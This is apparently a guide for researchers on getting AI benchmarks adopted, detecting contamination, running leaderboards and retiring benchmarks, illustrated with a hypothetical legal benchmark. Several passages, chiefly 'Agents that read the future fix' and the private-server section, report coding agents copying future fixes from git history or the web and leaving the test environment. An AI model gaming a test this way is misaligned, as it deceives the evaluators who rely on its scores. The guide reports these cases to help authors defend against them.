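| Wei's condition | BIG-Bench | Benchmarks that spread |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 examples | Easily met | AIME 2025 has 30 problems and GPQA Diamond 198 |
| One main score | Hidden behind too many parts | Nearly all have one |
| Little work to run | Not met | True of the question sets; SWE-bench Verified takes more work |
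| Accurate grading | Varied with the task | Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU spread despite many errors |
| A task people care about | Not met by tasks such as closing brackets | Mostly met, with contest mathematics and software repair |

A benchmark clearly doesn't have to be large for developers to use it. AIME 2025 is so small that a score of 90% has a standard error of about five points, yet no benchmark appeared in more announcements. Accurate answers don't seem to be necessary either. Baack and colleagues point out that over 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse criticised its answers in July 2025. That share is less striking because nearly half of the year was still to come, but the criticism at least didn't stop developers from using the exam.

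A benchmark probably doesn't even need to test an important task for developers to use it. BIG-Bench Hard included recommending films and closing brackets, and Wei himself says these tasks allow no real conclusion about a model's intelligence. The best-supported reasons for using a benchmark are therefore that it gives one clear score and takes little work to use, which are also the factors a small group can influence most.

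A more basic weakness of the list is that Wei based it on benchmarks he already knew had succeeded. Plenty of forgotten benchmarks probably had one score and simple code too. Wei's experience with MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test he created at Google, suggests that they lacked connections inside a developer. He worked on MGSM with a researcher from another team who liked the test, and it gained some popularity in that team. A doctoral student outside the company doesn't have that advantage.

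### Steps for an author

A small group can't make a developer use its benchmark, but it can remove most of the reasons not to.

1. **Read recent system cards before settling the format.** Wu, in *Benchmark Radar Day 7*, describes a hand-made ranking of benchmarks by the number of model cards that cite them. It is one person's project, but it covers documents that Baack and colleagues left out. The law faculty would find that Anthropic's September card already has a section on a Legal Agent Benchmark, so it should be able to explain in one sentence what its own test adds.
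2. **Choose one main score.** For the law faculty, this could be the share of tasks on which an agent found every overruling decision. Results by area of law can go underneath.
3. **Make it run in software that developers already have.** Inspect is one choice. Another is Harbor, which came with Terminal-Bench 2.0 and which, according to Snorkel AI, most teams that build agents now use. Someone from outside the group should then try to run the benchmark from the written instructions alone. If this takes more than a day, the instructions or the code need work.
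4. **Run the current models first, and offer to run others.** Wei does this because people whose model scores well tend to promote the benchmark. The group should promise to publish low scores too, or its leaderboard will fill up with flattering ones.
5. **Look for a person, not a company.** Wei recommends winning over managers, who can ask their staff to run a benchmark. An academic could start with a former student who works on evaluation, and send ten failures with explanations instead of a link to the paper.
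6. **Allow others to publish corrected versions.** The licence should permit this and require a new name or version number. The authors can offer to help, as Jimenez and Yang did, which gives them some say in the result.
7. **Specify the settings for a comparable score.** Developers will use their own harness anyway, but a reader can then see what they changed.
8. **Search for the benchmark's name after every major release.** Authors can't rely on developers to tell them, so a distinctive name helps.

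The group may also find that its benchmark draws little attention outside law. Wei once made a benchmark of tissue images that gained only 40 citations and no following outside medical image analysis. He advises people who build specialised benchmarks to focus on what experts in their field value. If law firms and court libraries use the law faculty's results to choose a research tool, that may matter more than a mention in a developer's launch announcement. It could also lead to such a mention, since developers want to sell to law firms.

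### What adoption is worth

Using a benchmark can change what developers work on. Wei thinks a key job of a team's leader is to decide which benchmark to improve on, and credits GSM8K with encouraging work on reasoning. A university group that gets developers to care about a neglected weakness may influence models it could never afford to train.

Outside tests can also inform decisions about risk, as SWE-bench did at OpenAI and CyberGym did at Anthropic, but the developer interprets the results. In one of Anthropic's own tests, on running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are reasonable, and they show why a benchmark's author should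 state before the test which score would be concerning.

Launch announcements are a less reliable guide to a model's ability, partly because developers choose what to include. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview led the best published competitor on 17 of the 18 comparisons in the model's system card. Anthropic ran its own model on its own harness and took the competitors' scores from their developers' publications.

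Which model ranks first can depend on the version of the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% and Mythos Preview scored 82.0%. The later comparison by R&D World used the same score for Mythos Preview but gave GPT-5.5's score on version 2.1, which was 78.2%. A reader who ignores the version numbers would put Mythos Preview almost four points ahead.

Developers also decide what a benchmark is supposed to show. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the releases in the study by Baack and colleagues presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". GPQA was designed to provide hard questions for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but developers mostly use it to show how much their models know.

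Developers seem to report their own scores fairly honestly, at least on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran that benchmark on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
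| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences between Epoch AI's scores and the published scores for the eight models was statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. For the other seven models, the published scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, and six of the seven were higher. This could be due to chance or to developers using slightly better settings.

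Comparing published scores with Epoch AI's would have missed moderate exaggeration. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of two to three points, so a published score had to be roughly four to six points too high to stand out. A stricter test was possible because both sets of scores came from the same questions.

Larger gaps do occur. Anthropic published a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that the evaluations used different settings, but couldn't identify the differences. The eight-model comparison left this case out because it included only one model per developer.

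An independent run also can't reveal that a developer trained its model to do well on the benchmark, because the model will score just as well for an outsider. A held-out set can help. Wei passes on a suggestion from Christopher Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, to pair one with a public set. Developers can then run the public part without asking anyone, which keeps the benchmark easy to adopt. The benchmark's authors have to run the private part on each important model themselves, and pay for it.

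## Maintaining a benchmark and retiring it

Once developers report scores on a benchmark, they try to raise them. Some of this work improves the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and some only prepares the model for the test. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) compares the problem to coaching for IQ tests, where practice raises people's scores on the practised tasks but makes those scores a worse predictor of how they will do on other tasks.

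After releasing a benchmark, researchers have to keep its software working and keep checking what a rising score means. The repairs alone take time. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, shows that within a week SWE-bench users reported software environments that failed to build and tasks that lacked test parameters. They also asked how reliably the reference solutions pass and requested version numbers.

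### How answers reach a model

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five routes by which answers can reach a model. In the law faculty's benchmark, they might look like this:

- The training data contains the task, perhaps reworded or translated.
- The training data contains the material behind the task, such as a textbook that lists overruled precedents.
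- Training continued after the event in question, so a model that should predict the result of an appeal already knows it.
- The model has practised on so many similar tasks that it recognises the pattern.
- The agent finds the answer during the test, on a website or in a file that the group forgot to delete.

Holding tasks out blocks only the first route on the list. Whether the textbook is a problem depends on what is being claimed about the model. Recalling an overruled precedent demonstrates legal knowledge, but not the ability to search court files.

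Angulo and colleagues had two people code 38 system cards, benchmark papers and test reports, and none addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed about the details, so the list of routes works better as a checklist for authors than as a way to grade other people's papers.

### Detecting contamination

A developer can search its training data for text that overlaps with a benchmark, though the search misses reworded copies. Outsiders rarely have the data. If they can see a model's output probabilities, they can check whether it assigns suspiciously high probabilities to the benchmark's text, but later reinforcement learning can hide these signs of training on the benchmark.

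Authors can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their benchmark's files. A model that reproduces the string has almost certainly seen a file containing it. This check can miss a model that has seen the tasks, because someone could have copied them without the string.

Sometimes a model's reasoning suggests that it saw information about a benchmark task during training. One SWE-bench Verified task required a setting called edit_only, which the task description didn't mention. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added edit_only in about version 4.1.

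Another method for detecting contamination compares scores on the original questions with scores on reworded ones. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested it on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The method flagged six of eight models trained on the original test with standard settings, and neither of two models trained only on legitimate practice questions. It missed all eight models trained on a reworded test, though a comparison with newly written questions exposed this contamination.

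### How much contamination raises scores

The clearest measurements of leakage come from experiments that deliberately train models on the answers. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options and a correct choice that depended on a private fact. He trained two copies of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on every task. The copy that had seen the fact scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the advantage.

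*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar effect with heavier contamination. It added three copies of six whole benchmarks to a small model's training data, and the model's average score was 10.8 points higher than with clean data alone. Both experiments used open-weight models much smaller than frontier models, and both repeated the answers on purpose. Accidental exposure could have a smaller effect, but larger models also memorise more.

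Contamination matters less for rankings if every model benefits equally. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on original and reworded questions, and no model moved more than three places. The correlation between the rankings was 0.997, or 0.972 with newly written questions. The largest apparent advantage from contamination was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

This is more reassuring about the ranking of those models than about their scores. In Singh's experiment, most of the advantage remained after the questions were reworded, so a comparison with reworded questions could miss it. Xiao and Cheng also treated Llama 2 as a clean baseline, although *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU for that model. The 47 models are also several generations old.

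Outsiders have only indirect evidence of whether closed frontier models were trained on a benchmark's questions. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only the description of a bug and asked which file contained it. The models were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on unfamiliar projects. Familiarity with famous projects could explain part of the gap, and finding the file is only one step in a repair. Developers can check for overlap with the training data directly. In *IronLLM* (2026), which covers a family of small models, removing the overlapping questions changed most scores by less than 2.5 points.

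Contamination alone could therefore explain a five-point lead on an old public benchmark, but probably not a 30-point lead, unless a developer had deliberately trained on the answers.

### What each defence costs

| Defence | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Extra tasks, and the authors must run every important model | Similar tasks may be in the training data, and closed models' developers receive the questions |
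| Regularly renewed tasks | New tasks, graders and model runs for as long as the benchmark lasts | A new batch may be harder or easier than the last |
| Tasks dated after training | Little, if the source records have dates | Fewer tasks qualify with each new model, and agents may find the answers online |
| Private server | Staff and machines to run submissions | Teams can tune their systems to the scores they get back |
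| Near-zero launch score | Nothing | It covers only the models that existed at launch |

LiveCodeBench stays current by continually collecting new programming problems. Collecting whole software projects is harder. *Behind SWE-rebench* describes how Nebius, a cloud company, started from SWE-bench's open-source code, which could run on only one machine. To keep collecting tasks, Nebius had to search huge amounts of GitHub data, build thousands of containers and run thousands of agents in parallel. The law faculty has an easier task, because courts publish new rulings every week and its library already tracks them.

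Models may score lower on new tasks because the old ones had leaked into their training data or because the new ones are harder. Satish Chandra, a Google engineer, writes in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* (Communications of the ACM) that models did far worse on SWE-bench-Live, a set of more recent tasks, than on the original SWE-bench. He sees this as a possible sign of contamination. To check whether the new tasks are harder, a group can keep an open-weight model whose training ended before either batch appeared and run it on both. If that model also does worse on the new batch, at least part of the drop is due to difficulty.

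A private server hides the tests from most people, but the group should still limit how often a team can submit. The group also can't assume that agents will stay inside the test environment, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### What a near-zero launch score leaves open

ProgramBench illustrates the argument that a score near zero rules out memorised answers. The source code of FFmpeg and SQLite is public and was very probably in the training data, yet every model scored 0% at launch. The models therefore couldn't reproduce complete working programs from memory, but they could still have remembered large parts, because a program fails if it fails a single test.

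The launch score also doesn't measure models that developers train afterwards. ProgramBench's tasks took few resources to build, so a developer could make thousands of similar ones and train on them without using the original 200. This is the danger shash42 warns about. If scores later rise to 80%, models may have become better at building software, or only at rebuilding existing command-line programs.

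As a partial check, Angulo and colleagues suggest deciding before testing on changes that shouldn't affect the ability in question, such as new names and numbers, and then reporting scores on both versions. SciEval, a science test, generates some of its questions afresh. Fodor reports that GPT-4 scored 65% on its public physics questions and 26% on the generated ones. GPT-4 is an old model, and the generated questions may have been harder, but a gap that wide needs an explanation.

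### Leaderboard rules

SWE-bench's maintainers accepted more than 300 entries from outside teams. Yang told Snorkel AI that the maintainers began requiring every team to submit its trajectories after some incidents, which he didn't describe. The trajectories let other people learn from an entry and check whether the agent cheated. Terminal-Bench has adopted the same rule.

SWE-bench's rules on labelling submissions were too loose. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found that only 61 of the 134 public entries for SWE-bench Verified had a single usable model name. Some entries named the same model in different ways, and others gave a web address. A submission form with required fields for the model, scaffold, versions and number of attempts would have prevented most of this. The form should also require the result for every task, since ten entries for SWE-bench Multimodal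 gave only a total and so could not be compared task by task.

### Agents that read the future fix

Each SWE-bench container holds a project as it was before a programmer fixed a bug. Git, the software that stores a project's history, can keep later versions in the same folder. The maintainers had written code to hide those versions and believed it worked, but an agent could still find the fix and copy it by requesting the whole history instead of the history up to the current version.

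After the FAIR coding team reported this copying, the maintainers said they had missed it because only recent models seemed to do it. They released new containers without the later versions and started building a website where anyone could search the trajectories. They said the leak had affected a tiny fraction of runs, but they based this on a quick search because they had no automatic way to check old entries.

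Angulo and colleagues cite a later study in which blocking access to future versions lowered scores. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has found agents copying published fixes from project histories and the web on newer benchmarks too. A group should therefore repeat its search for leaked answers whenever it rebuilds its containers or a stronger model comes out.

### Correcting tasks without losing old scores

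Suppose users report that ten of the law faculty's 200 tasks are faulty. Four are impossible because a court file is missing, and the other six have wrong answers in the key. Models A and B had failed all ten. The group removes the four impossible tasks, corrects the six answers and regrades its stored outputs. With the new key, A gets four of the six right and B gets one. The group also runs a new model, C.

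| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86 of 200 (43.0%) | 90 of 196 (45.9%) |
| B | 74 of 200 (37.0%) | 75 of 196 (38.3%) |
| C | Not run | 88 of 196 (44.9%) |

A reader who compared C's score with A's old score would think C was better. On the same version, A is two tasks ahead, which chance could easily explain. The group should keep both columns online, list the changed tasks and never replace an old score without changing the version number.

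Regrading costs nothing in model fees, but it works only if the models' instructions stay the same. If the group rewrites eight task descriptions, it needs to run five models three times on each of those tasks. Those 120 new rollouts cost about $600 at $5 each. If a developer has retired one of the models, the group can still compare all five on the unchanged tasks.

The harness needs a version number too. The SWE-bench team warns that results from releases 1.x and 2.x of its simple agent may not be comparable. Version 1.x extracted commands from the model's text, while 2.x uses the model's built-in tool calling.

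### When to retire a benchmark

Suppose 10 of the 200 answers in a benchmark's key are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95%. To score 97%, a model would have to match at least four of the wrong answers, either by making the same mistakes as the benchmark's authors or by having seen the key. Scores above 95% are therefore a poor measure of ability.

The limit is only as accurate as the estimated error rate. Five errors in a random sample of 100 questions would put the limit anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for SWE-bench Verified implied a limit of at least 90%, and OpenAI's later audit lowered it to about 84%.

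The table gives five signs that a group can check, with the evidence for SWE-bench Verified.

| Sign | How to check | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| The best score is near the limit | Audit a random sample of tasks | 80.9%, with a limit of about 84% |
| Most remaining failures involve faulty tasks | Reread the tasks that strong models fail | OpenAI found serious faults in at least 59.4% of 138 such tasks |
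| Chance could explain the gaps between neighbours | Compare results task by task | Liu and colleagues could separate none of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top 30 |
| The ranking changes with the scaffold or harness | Run two models with two scaffolds | One scaffold beat another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o |
| Models know the answers | Ask for a task's text or solution | All three models that OpenAI questioned reproduced some |

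A ranking that changes with the scaffold is a weak reason by itself to retire a benchmark, because a group can hold the scaffold constant. The evidence on faulty tasks is also disputable. The ten best entries all failed the same 51 tasks, and Liu and colleagues doubt that faults are the main reason. People had estimated that 14% of those tasks would take under 15 minutes, compared with 49% of the 285 tasks that all ten entries solved. So difficulty explains at least some of the failures. But hard tasks can have unfair tests too, and OpenAI's reviewers have more direct evidence because they read the tasks.

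Deleting the tasks that no longer separate a benchmark's leaders makes it cheaper to run and widens the gaps between scores, but it does not make those gaps more reliable. Liu and colleagues dropped every task that the top 20 entries had all solved or all failed, which left 209 of the 500. The gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, and three neighbouring pairs swapped places. But a statistical test still could not separate any neighbouring pair, because tasks with the same result for both entries cancel out in the comparison.

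Adding more of the same tasks is hardly better. Liu and colleagues calculate that it would take about 26,000 tasks to separate typical neighbours at the top of the ranking. A harder successor can also saturate quickly. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

A benchmark that is not useful for comparing the leading models may still work for weaker ones. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives more than twice as much information about an average entry as about one in the top ten. A retirement notice should therefore state which models the benchmark can no longer compare, so that people who build small open models can keep using it.

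### When the student leaves

SWE-bench's upkeep has depended more on particular people than on a university. Yang began this line of work as a master's student at Princeton and went on to Stanford for his doctorate. The team also seems to have kept going by doing new work that could become papers. Most entries in the SWE-bench website's news list from March 2024 to November 2025 announce new tools or benchmarks, and few announce repairs.

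Other organisations took over parts of the work but not the whole benchmark. OpenAI paid for the review that produced SWE-bench Verified, and later abandoned that version. Nebius used the code to start a separate, renewable benchmark. Epoch AI built its own setup, which runs SWE-bench Verified in 62 minutes on one large rented machine. The engineer who described that setup was also advertising for someone to lead the institute's benchmarking, so an institute can also depend on a few people.

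A company can provide money and machines that a university lacks, but it may lose interest once the benchmark stops being useful to it. An institute is more likely to keep publishing results for models from rival developers, though it may not repair the tasks. In either case, the original group should keep the right to publish corrections.

The law faculty should choose a successor, most likely someone in the library, at least six months before its doctoral student leaves. The successor needs the accounts and passwords, the held-out tasks, the stored outputs and the list of known faults. They should also run one model on the benchmark by following the written instructions while the student is still there to answer questions. If nobody will take the job, the faculty should close the leaderboard to new entries, publish the held-out tasks and mark the last version with the date maintenance stopped.
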